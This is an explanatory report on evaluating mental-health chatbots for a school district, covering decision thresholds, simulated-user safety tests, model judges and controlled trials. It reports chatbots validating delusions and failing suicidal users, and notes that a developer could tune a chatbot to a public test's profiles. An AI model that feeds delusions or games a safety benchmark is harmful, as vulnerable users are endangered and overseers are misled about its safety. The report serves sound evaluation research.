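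Great need can therefore justify a much lower bar, but exam nerves create far less need than pancreatic cancer. A suicidal teenager on a six-month waiting list is a harder case, because a chatbot could help her more but also harm her more. If having no counsellor doubles *B* without changing *H*, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If it also doubles *H*, because nobody is there to notice that things are going wrong, the threshold stays at 0.8. The APA suggests that people in poor or rural areas may be at greater risk of depending on chatbots because they have few other options.

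Waiting also harms pupils only if the chatbot can be expected to do more good than harm. If *H* is four times *B*, a chatbot with a 0.9 chance of working has an expected benefit of half of *B* per user, which pupils miss during a delay. With a 0.6 chance, the expected result is a loss equal to *B*, so pupils are better off waiting.

US device law already makes some allowance for need. FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) describes a programme under which the agency accepted more uncertainty about devices for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions, provided that the probable benefits still outweighed the risks. Congress also exempts some devices for very small groups of patients from the usual proof of effectiveness, though anxiety is far too common to qualify. It required an ethics committee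 to approve the use of these exempt devices at each facility, but has since relaxed some of the controls.

The APA also objects on political grounds, calling it "an abdication of our responsibility" to put unregulated chatbots ahead of investment in human care. That worry is realistic for a school board that sees a chatbot as a cheap substitute for a counsellor, but less so for a town that has advertised for a counsellor for two years and found nobody. One question the APA wants researchers to answer is whether AI tools can safely support patients on long waiting lists, and it would be sensible to look for evidence among those patients.

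Ambrose also supports some regulation. The report recommends rules on how chatbots handle children's suicidal thoughts, clear standards for licensed AI professional services, and more money for research. Both sides would apparently accept a targeted requirement to show that a chatbot responds properly in a crisis, but they disagree about how much else its maker must prove.

### When pupils already use ChatGPT

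Nicholas Jacobson's warning that strict rules can push people towards unregulated chatbots has more force if many people already use them. According to MedTech Dive, William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the FDA's advisers about a study in which nearly a quarter of large language model users said they had used one for mental health. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* says young people increasingly turn to AI for emotional support even though independent testing has found safety risks.

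For a pupil who would otherwise confide in ChatGPT, even a mediocre support tool may be an improvement. But a district that offers one will also reach pupils who would otherwise have used nothing. Suppose 10,000 pupils use the district's tool, 3,000 of whom would otherwise have used a general-purpose chatbot, and that the chatbot seriously harms four users in a thousand while the district's tool harms two. The tool then prevents six serious harms among the 3,000 but causes 14 among the other 7,000. Eight more pupils are harmed overall, even though the tool is safer than the chatbot, and it would have to do a lot of good to outweigh that.

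The result reverses if most users are switching. At 6,000 out of 10,000, the district's chatbot prevents 12 harms and causes 8. So the district needs to know who would use its chatbot and what they use now, which it could learn from an anonymous survey before buying anything. Some pupils will also use both, and the school's endorsement may make them trust chatbots in general more than they should.

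The APA and Abinader argue that untested chatbots should also be held to a standard because they are so widely used. That would be the better solution, but a school district cannot impose a standard on ChatGPT.

### When the district can try it first

The formula assumes that the district must either release the chatbot to everyone or withhold it. Doctors can usually order a test before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's second paper, derives two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat straight away above the upper one, and order a test in between.

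For the district, the test could be a trial with 500 of its 50,000 pupils. Suppose again that *H* is four times *B*, and that the trial would pass 80 per cent of chatbots that work and 5 per cent of those that don't. If *p* is 0.6, releasing the chatbot to everyone has an expected loss of 50,000*B*. Running the trial first, and releasing only after a pass, has an expected gain of about 19,300*B*. The trial is the best choice for any *p* between about 0.23 and 0.95, though the upper threshold would be lower if the remaining pupils lost something by waiting. Even so, the range covers most of the positions that a maker and its critics are likely to take, so they could disagree strongly about whether the chatbot works and still agree to a small trial.

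The trial is hardest to justify for the 500 pupils in it. At *p* = 0.6, their expected harm exceeds their expected benefit, and they take that risk for everyone else's sake, which is why a trial needs consent and an ethics committee. If a safeguard such as a counsellor on call reduced the possible harm from 4*B* to *B*, the threshold for those pupils would fall to 0.5, and taking part would be reasonable for them too. The APA would want more before any child used the product. It calls for independent audits of all AI models intended for wellness or mental health before public release, and for independent testing of systems that children can use.

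A small trial is also much less informative about rare disasters. If a chatbot is dangerous because it badly fails one pupil in a thousand, a trial with 500 pupils has about a 60 per cent chance of including no such case. If a trial passes 80 per cent of good chatbots and 60 per cent of dangerous ones, a pass would raise *p* from 0.6 to only 0.67. That is still below 0.8, so the district should not release the chatbot even if it passes, and the trial would have exposed 500 pupils without affecting the decision. Evidence about rare failures has to come from elsewhere, such as large numbers of simulated conversations.

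The information can also go out of date. Lenz points out that under current quality rules, a design change prompts a maker to verify a released device again, but a generative product's performance can drift without any distinct change. A trial is worth running only if its result can change the decision. A district that signs a five-year contract for all 50,000 pupils has already made that decision, even if it calls the first term a pilot.

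## Tests with simulated users and expert raters

A developer can look for failures that a small trial would probably miss by having a second language model play the pupil in thousands of conversations before any real pupil uses the chatbot. Clinicians or a third model then score the conversations. These tests are cheap and put nobody at risk, and they could supply much of the evidence for the FDA's proposed "benchmarking" stage. Their value depends on whether the scores are accurate and the simulated pupil behaves like a real one.

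### How a test for suicide risk works

VERA-MH is a free, open-source test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Staff at Spring Health, an American mental health company, developed it with outside advice. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe how it runs:

1. **Write the user profiles.** There are 100, of which 30 have a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 none. The developers assigned other traits at random, such as age, isolation and willingness to disclose suicidal thoughts. Language models drafted parts of the biographies and some typical phrases, and clinicians checked the results.
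2. **Collect conversations.** A language model plays each profile in two conversations with the chatbot, each up to 30 turns long.
3. **Score them.** Another model, the judge, answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of AI. In each area the judge starts with the most serious failures, and the first "yes" settles the rating.
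4. **Combine the ratings.** The judge rates the chatbot's behaviour in each area as best practice, as flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone, or as having a high potential for harm. It can also mark an area as not relevant to the conversation. The final result is a table of 20 percentages, because the developers did not want to reduce safety to one number.

In May 2026 a full run of VERA-MH cost around $220 per chatbot. The developer can also see from the questions which failure led to a bad rating. But VERA-MH rates only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups, timers or alerts to staff. If the district's chatbot is supposed to alert a counsellor, somebody has to test the alert separately.

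*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tests how well general-purpose models conduct therapy. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) uses automated red-teaming, which means searching deliberately for failures. It simulates people with alcohol use disorder over several therapy sessions.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to people with psychosis. The researchers started from READI, a framework for deciding whether an AI mental health tool is ready for use. Safety is one of READI's six components, but the framework gives no way to measure it, so they turned part of it into seven yes-or-no questions.

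| Test | Who plays the user | Chatbots tested | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH, early version | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3, using 10 profiles | GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 90 conversations |
| MindEval | Claude Haiku 4.5, using 50 profiles | 12 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 conversations per model |
| Alcohol red-teaming | Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 15 profiles | Six AI agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI | 369 sessions |
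| Psychosis study | Nobody (16 fixed messages) | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 | 64 single replies |

In MindEval, average scores ranged from 2.16 to 3.83 out of 6. Models did worse with severely ill patients and in conversations of 40 turns rather than 20. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 beat the 27-billion one, so a bigger model was not always better. Steenstra and colleagues found AI therapists that validated delusions or failed to calm a suicidal patient. In the psychosis study, Llama suggested a "physical or metaphysical barrier" for protection in reply to someone who claimed magical powers and saw enemies as green shadows.

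Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the scores are now more useful for judging the tests than for choosing a chatbot.

### Whether the judge agrees with clinicians

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared VERA-MH's automatic judge with six clinicians on 90 conversations, each rated by three of the clinicians. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77. The main judge, GPT-4o, scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. By this measure, the judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

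The four AI judges were less good at the most important task, recognising a high potential for harm. When most of the clinicians gave that rating, the judges agreed only 77 to 85 per cent of the time. Running the same judge again would not help much, because each model's repeated ratings were nearly identical (0.92 to 0.98), so it would mostly repeat its mistakes. Using several different models, as Bentley and colleagues suggest, makes more sense.

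The clinicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard. They disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, and the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". All six worked for Spring Health and had trained on the same scoring guide, so outside clinicians might agree less.

An unchecked judge can also be badly wrong. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, reported that an earlier judge was more lenient than clinicians and gave the same rating only 41 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the area. The developers then rewrote the scoring guide and the judge's instructions. Anyone relying on such a test should ask whether clinicians have checked the version in use. Spring Health's check covered the version with ten profiles, and the test has changed since.

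How well AI judges agree with human raters seems to depend heavily on the question. In the psychosis study, two human raters created the reference answers for 448 judgements. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.75 against them on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a similar scale to alpha. Qwen scored 0.68, Kimi 0.56, and a majority vote of the three 0.74. The vote scored 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished a delusion. A model can easily check for a referral, but deciding whether a sympathetic sentence feeds a false belief takes more judgement. The human raters had no clinical training, so the reference answers to that question may also be weak.

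Agreement also can't show that the scoring guide is right. Reese and colleagues fail a chatbot if it challenges a delusion or gives any practical advice beyond a referral. This may be sensible for a chatbot, but they also cite clinical guidelines that recommend helping patients re-evaluate their beliefs. Under this rule, the district's chatbot would fail for suggesting a breathing exercise to a pupil with psychosis.

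### Why automatic safety scores are unreliable

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most discouraging evidence on model judges. Its first dataset, MentalBench-100k, contains 10,000 messages from counselling datasets, each with one human reply and replies from nine models. For the second, MentalAlign-70k, three experts with psychiatric training and four model judges scored the replies to 1,000 of those messages from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including safety.

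The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. In its "consistency" form it is

ICC = *V*/(*V* + *E*),

where *V* is the variance between the chatbots and *E* is the variance left over when the raters disagree about them. A judge that always gave half a point more than the experts would still have perfect consistency, because it would put the chatbots in the same order with the same gaps. A stricter form, "absolute agreement", counts that half point against the judge.

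Consistency between judges and experts ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance, meaning how well a reply offers practical next steps. For safety, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.69, depending on the judge. The best safety figure, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.96, so its true reliability could be poor or excellent. All four judges also rated safety higher than the experts did, by 0.12 to 0.25 points on average.

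Part of the problem may be that the models were similarly safe. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, while their guidance scores ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. These averages give a *V* of about 0.2 for guidance and 0.03 for safety. If the judges' errors were the same size for both, with *E* at 0.02, the ICC would be 0.91 for guidance and 0.60 for safety. Whatever the cause, these judges can't be trusted to pick the safer of two fairly safe chatbots.

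Even a high ICC would not have shown that a judge can spot a reply that puts a pupil in danger. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over 1,000 conversations before comparing the raters, so their figures describe how well a judge ranks models, not how well it assesses individual replies.

VERA-MH's better results are not directly comparable because it uses a different statistic and many more at-risk users. Its narrow questions probably also help. Belli and colleagues found that asking one question at a time made both clinicians and models more consistent. The district could reasonably let a model check whether a chatbot gave a crisis number and have clinicians read a sample of conversations for subtler harm.

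### How lifelike the simulated users are

A model playing a distressed person tends to write too much and too politely. Early simulated users in VERA-MH sent several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers instructed the model to match each profile's language and to leave when the conversation stopped being useful. Many simulated users now leave in apparent frustration, which is probably more realistic.

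Clinicians who rated the early version gave the simulated users a median of 4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented their problems, but 3 for how they communicated. Their judgement of how openly a user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the user's profile in only 36.5 per cent of ratings. This is a serious weakness, because a pupil who only hints at suicide is harder to help than one who says it outright. A test in which simulated users say plainly what they were meant to hint at will make a chatbot look safer than it is.

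For MindEval, ten psychologists pretended to be patients, and the researchers compared their messages with those of a model playing a patient. Detailed instructions made the model write more like the psychologists, but it was still too cooperative. One psychologist said the simulated patient "often felt too easy to work with" because it shared information quickly and accepted suggestions right away.

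Steenstra and colleagues modelled their simulated patients' thoughts and feelings in more detail. Before each reply, the model generates the patient's interpretation of the therapist's message, then updates ten ratings, such as hopelessness and craving. Nine people with experience or knowledge of treating addiction rated the results 3.77 out of 5 for realism. The simulated patients also filled in standard questionnaires, and their hopelessness scores correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with the levels in their profiles. However, the model had those levels in its instructions when it answered, so the correlation mainly shows that it followed them.

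None of these checks compared the simulated users' messages with messages from real people in distress. Belli and colleagues point out that even the clinicians' ratings are hard to interpret, because clinicians know how people talk in therapy, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

An even bigger problem for the district is that VERA-MH's early profiles included nobody under 18, which its developers attributed to the extra complexity of testing safety for young people. Simply adding "14 years old, with a language disorder" to a profile could produce a caricature. Pombal and colleagues found that a model playing a 60-year-old lawyer with a traumatic old case sounded excessively ominous. Belli and colleagues left race out of their profiles because they worry about stereotypes, especially of people who belong to several groups at once.

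A simulated disabled pupil might make spelling mistakes in every line but explain her feelings clearly, while a real one may spell well and struggle to explain how she feels. The district could ask disabled pupils and their teachers to correct the profiles. It could also compare the simulated messages with real ones that pupils and their parents have agreed to share.

### From test scores to real people

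The best evidence that good test scores may not carry over to real use comes from medicine. In a randomised study led from Oxford and published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. Some participants used one of three language models, and the others formed a control group. Both groups had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek.

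The models named the conditions far more often on their own than people did with their help. According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, people who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing the right care and were worse at identifying conditions. They often gave the model incomplete information and had difficulty using its suggestions.

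MindEval's simulated patients unrealistically volunteered information and accepted advice, so a test with them skips the two steps at which real people went wrong. For example, a chatbot might give the right advice in 95 per cent of simulated conversations about an overdose. If only 60 in 100 real pupils mentioned the tablets, and half of those who got the right advice followed it, fewer than 30 of the 100 would get help.

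Bean's participants were not ill, and they may have taken less care over an invented headache than over a real one. The models dated from 2024, and a newer one that asked better questions could close part of the gap, though it would have less influence over whether people follow its advice. The VERA-MH results suggest that somewhat newer models still had room for improvement. GPT-4o, as judge, rated half of the 90 conversations potentially harmful because the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

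Expertise does not necessarily solve the problem. *Exploring patient trust* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. The trial had only 50 physicians, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Simulated tests are even weaker as evidence of benefit. VERA-MH measures only safety, so a chatbot could earn its top rating in every area without making anyone less anxious. MindEval scores the quality of therapy but acknowledges that this is a proxy for whether patients get better.

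Tests with simulated users also cannot measure harm that builds over months. VERA-MH treats every conversation as the first, so it cannot detect a pupil's growing dependence on the chatbot. Steenstra and colleagues tried to simulate the passage of time by having a language model generate a diary of the patient's next week after each session. The model also determines whether the patient relapsed, dropped out of treatment or attempted suicide. These stories may suggest what to watch for in a real trial, but they are a language model's guesses. The researchers note that nobody has shown that assessments with human actors can predict whether real patients will deteriorate.

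### Rejecting a chatbot and checking an update

A bad result in a test with simulated users is more informative than a good one, because simulated users tend to be easier to help than real people. A chatbot that fails with them will probably fail with some pupils too.

Tests with simulated users can find serious faults at low cost. Suppose a chatbot responds dangerously in one in 20 conversations with high-risk users. A standard VERA-MH run includes 60 such conversations, so a judge that catches 77 per cent of failures has about a 90 per cent chance of flagging at least one. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations, the district would need about 3,900 conversations with the same judge, costing roughly $4,300 at the same price per conversation.

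The human work would cost more. In Bentley and colleagues' comparison, about 4 per cent of the judge's ratings were false alarms, in which it rated the potential for harm as high and a clinician did not. At that rate, 3,900 conversations with five ratings each would produce more than 750 false alarms for somebody to read.

A developer could also tune its chatbot to do well on VERA-MH, since the profiles are public. The district should therefore add some private profiles of its own and run the test itself, or pay someone independent to run it.

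The district can use the same profiles to test both versions when the chatbot's maker replaces the underlying model, but it needs enough conversations to tell a real change from chance. If the rate of dangerous replies rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the difference could easily be luck with 200 conversations per version, but that would be unlikely with 1,000. The judge may change as well, because companies can alter their models without notice. The district should save the old conversations so that the current judge can score both sets.

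## Controlled trials with adults

Simulated users can't recover from depression, so a maker has to test its chatbot on people to show that it relieves distress. Most controlled trials so far have involved adults. In the best-known one, depression fell more among people who used a chatbot than among people on a waitlist, but in two later trials chatbots built for therapy did no better than ChatGPT or a digital workbook.

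### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a chatbot for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth College has been developing since 2019. It runs on a language model that the team trained further on therapy dialogues curated by experts. In March 2025, Michael Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a randomised trial of it, which the college funded.

The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Each had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. For four weeks the app prompted its users every day, and for another four they could keep using it without prompts. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental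 health symptoms*, an outside appraisal, gives the main results:

| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (average fall on the PHQ-9, a 27-point scale) | 6.13 points with Therabot, 2.63 on the waitlist | 7.93 points with Therabot, 4.22 on the waitlist |
| Anxiety (effect size, 95% confidence interval) | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Concerns about weight (effect size, 95% confidence interval) | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

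The effect size for depression was roughly 0.6 at both time points, calculated by dividing the difference between the groups by the standard deviation of the changes. These are good results for a month of using software, but the confidence intervals are wide. The effect on weight concerns after eight weeks, for example, could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reported that Therabot users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent from where they started. If the waitlist group began at the same level, its symptoms fell by about 27 per cent without the chatbot. That is more than half of the improvement Therabot users showed by week eight, so only the remaining 3.7 points on the depression scale can be attributed to being given Therabot.

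Jacobson called the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so his comparison is between people in different studies, who may have differed in how ill they were or how much they wanted treatment. C4TBH, the Dartmouth research centre where Jacobson works, says future research should include an active control and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

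Seven people withdrew, unusually few for a trial of an app. Participants were willing to try AI and fairly well educated, with about 60 per cent holding a degree. Around 27 per cent were already receiving other treatment, so the trial did not test Therabot on its own. Because participants were randomly assigned, that treatment is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

Staff reviewed Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Users sent 260 messages each on average, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. That rate is low, but at 28 interventions per 106 users, the district's 50,000 pupils would need about 13,000. Pupils would mostly be less ill than the people in the trial, but even a tenth of that rate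 would leave a counselling team with about 1,300 interventions to make.

This supervision weakens the trial's evidence on safety more than its evidence on benefit. Most participants never needed an intervention, so staff contact is unlikely to account for much of the average improvement. But nobody knows what would have happened to the others if staff had not called, so a district that gave out the same software without the staff could not assume it would be as safe. Heinz said that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

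### How the comparison group changes the result

Therabot users got a new app, a daily reminder to think about how they were feeling, and a reason to expect to improve, as well as the chatbot's advice. People on the waitlist knew they would have to wait for Therabot, and some may have put off looking for other help as a result. Both groups then rated their own symptoms, knowing which group they were in. All of this could make the conversations look more effective than they were. The researchers planned to have equal contact with both groups where possible, but they could not give both groups the same expectation of improving.

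In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a small trial, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned adults to one of three groups for three weeks. The final sample had 147 people: 44 used ChatMind, a chatbot for solution-focused therapy; 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them; and 43 only filled in questionnaires. The third group would get ChatMind afterwards, so it was in effect a waitlist.

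On the PHQ-9, ChatMind beat the waitlist with an effect size of 0.47 and ChatGPT beat it with 0.44, a difference of 0.03 between the two chatbots. A buyer whose pupils already use ChatGPT would care more about that difference than about the 0.47 that ChatMind's maker could truthfully advertise. The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good, because the confidence interval around the difference extends nearly 0.4 either side. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, wellbeing or a second measure of depression. ChatMind users were less likely to complete all nine sessions (39 per cent, compared with 62 per cent of ChatGPT users).

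*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with a better control. In it, 322 adults received Limbic Care, a CBT app with a generative chatbot, and 218 received a digital workbook that taught the same exercises. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long using it. Anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

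The null result is informative because the researchers had planned for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 points on a 21-point anxiety scale. It also undermines the assumption, common in sales pitches, that a tool people use more must help them more. A school could get a similar benefit from a workbook, with no risk of invented answers, if its pupils used it. McFadyen and colleagues found that anxiety fell more among people who chose the app's guided sessions, but those people selected themselves, so the sessions may not have caused the difference.

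The three trials also differed in who ran them and how they looked for harm.

| | Therabot | ChatMind | Limbic Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | The team that developed it | University researchers, who recruited partly through an app owned by ChatMind's parent company | A team including employees of its maker, Limbic |
| People left out | Adults without significant symptoms of one of the three conditions | Anyone in psychiatric treatment | Anyone who reported a risk of self-harm or was in therapy, and heavy drinkers, among others |
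| How the researchers monitored harm | Staff supervised replies and contacted participants | An automatic detector in ChatMind directed users to helplines, and ChatGPT users had only its built-in safeguards | A weekly question to both groups about any new health problem |
| What they reported | 15 safety interventions and 13 corrections | No adverse events | No difference between the groups |

ChatMind's safety result is the hardest to interpret because no adverse events were reported among 147 adults in three weeks. Adverse events include headaches and bad colds, so a count of zero suggests that nobody was asking about them systematically. Limbic's weekly question is a better method because it measures harm the same way in both groups.

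Other researchers have controlled for expectation. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial in which 160 adults used either a generative or a scripted version of Woebot, a CBT chatbot. Neither participants nor researchers knew who had which version. This design isolates the effect of the generative part, but it can't show whether Woebot is better than nothing. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) gave 263 adults feedback written by an AI or a human, and told some of them the wrong source. Comparing people who got the same kind of feedback but believed different things about its source measures the effect of the belief.

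Few trials compare a chatbot with human help. *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline in Reducing Anxiety* (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2025) was a pilot with 124 people in Hong Kong. With about 62 people in each group, the confidence interval would extend about 0.35 standard deviations either side of the estimate, which is too wide to establish that a chatbot is as good as a nurse.

Comparing an app with a waitlist doesn't guarantee a favorable result. Flourish, a student wellbeing app, improved resilience compared with a waitlist but did not improve depression, anxiety or stress. The trial had 486 undergraduates at three US institutions, according to Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025).

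### Trials of general-purpose chatbots

Some of the largest trials have tested general-purpose models on people who were not seeking treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best known, a four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent test of the company's product.

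The researchers randomised how people communicated with ChatGPT (by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice) and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. With roughly 330 people in each text or voice group, the experiment could have detected a moderate effect but might have missed a small one.

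Another finding attracted more attention. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This is only a correlation, and lonely people may turn to a chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would only partly solve the problem, since someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and therefore chat more. Researchers could test whether heavy use causes the worse outcomes by randomly encouraging some heavy users to cut down.

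Everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether using ChatGPT for a month is better or worse than not using it. It therefore can't prove that ChatGPT is harmless, and people who cite it as proof that ChatGPT causes loneliness are relying on the correlation between use and loneliness.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did find that a chatbot's design had an effect. The researchers, mostly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, altered the internal activations of Llama 3.1, an open model, to make five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions and to one of two topics, their feelings or political issues. Participants talked with the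 chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warmer versions felt more attached, scoring 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended and 10 points higher on feeling understood. Talking about feelings instead of politics also increased reliance on the chatbot, by 7 points in the first week and 10 by the fourth. These differences are fairly small, but they come from random assignment, and they are relevant to support tools, which are meant to be warm and to talk about feelings.

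Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from the month of conversations. They compared the results with those of a second trial, in which 1,506 other people from the same pool had a single conversation. Comparing two separate trials is a little weaker than comparing groups within one, but both trials were large and most people completed them.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,302 British adults, some of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Three quarters of those people later said they had followed its advice. The figure was about 60 per cent even for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for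 life advice*. But their wellbeing had not improved over the longer term compared with that of people who had a casual conversation. The lack of benefit is not surprising after a single conversation. The willingness to follow the advice is more worrying, because people could follow bad advice just as readily. Some of the researchers worked at Limbic, though the trial did not test its product.

### What the reviews count

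The most useful recent review is *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots in the management of depressive and anxiety symptoms* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026), which combines 39 randomised trials. The average effects were small, at 0.31 for depression (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.46) and 0.28 for anxiety (0.05 to 0.51).

Most of that evidence comes from older technology. Only eight of the 39 trials used generative chatbots, and the combined effect in those eight was not statistically significant, possibly because there were so few trials. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. They also found signs that trials with disappointing results on depression had gone unpublished.

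They found no significant difference between trials with waitlists and trials with more demanding controls, which counts against the argument about waitlists. However, those trials also differed in their products, participants and length, which could easily hide an effect of the control group. ChatMind's trial changed only the control group, so it is more direct evidence, but it is one small trial.

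Other reviews report different averages. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an effect of 0.40 on depression in ten trials, but almost none on anxiety in eight. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports an average effect of 0.46 on depression across 11 trials, with an interval that includes zero. It also estimates that the true effect in a new, similar setting could range from a very large benefit (1.50) to a moderate harm (0.58). So a district needs evidence about its own chatbot and shouldn't expect it to achieve the average.

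These reviews cover only studies that ran a trial, and many studies did not. People in this debate often say that only 16 per cent of chatbots built on large language models have had rigorous clinical testing. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) gives the figure as a share of "interventions". SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) traced it to a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* by Yining Hua, Steve Siddals, John Torous and colleagues, which counted something else.

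Hua and colleagues reviewed 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 and sorted them into three levels, according to whether they tested if the software works technically, if people will use it, or if it has an effect on symptoms. Of the studies of chatbots built on large language models, 16 per cent had tested the effect on symptoms and 77 per cent were still in early validation. Across all 160 studies, including those of older scripted chatbots, 47 per cent had tested the effect on symptoms.

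The 16 per cent is therefore a share of published studies, not of products or users. It includes any study that measured whether symptoms improved, whether or not they did. According to SmarterArticles, the share of real products with such evidence is almost certainly lower, because many commercial chatbots never appear in the academic literature. That is probably right, but nobody has a complete list of products from which to calculate it. The figure is also becoming dated, because half of the generative trials that Sohn and colleagues found came out in 2025, after Hua's review had ended.

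### Who benefits, and what a short trial can miss

The evidence of benefit is strongest for adults who are already unwell. Sohn and colleagues found an average effect on depression of 0.64 in people with a clinical condition, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and only 0.07 in everyone else. They suggest that part of this pattern may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average. But that should affect the chatbot and control groups alike, so it does little to explain a difference between them. A more convincing explanation is that people with few symptoms have little room to improve.

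The school district's chatbot is for all pupils, most of whom are not depressed, so the adult trials give the district little reason to expect a measurable fall in depression. Pupils who are depressed might gain more, but they are also more likely to need the kind of staff who supervised Therabot.

Averages can also hide people who got worse. In the Therabot trial, the average fall in depression after four weeks was about equal to the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, about one in six Therabot users got no better or deteriorated, compared with about one in three people on the waitlist. Deterioration was therefore probably less common with Therabot, but the trial can't identify anyone whom the chatbot made worse. Researchers may also exclude the most important cases. In some exploratory analyses, McFadyen and colleagues left out nine people with unusually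 large changes in symptoms because such changes were probably measurement errors. This is common statistical practice, but a safety analysis should examine anyone who suddenly gets much worse.

In 23 of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues reviewed, the researchers reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events. Most of these trials were also too small to detect rare, serious harms. Excluding people at risk of self-harm, as Limbic's researchers did, makes such harms even less likely to show up in a trial.

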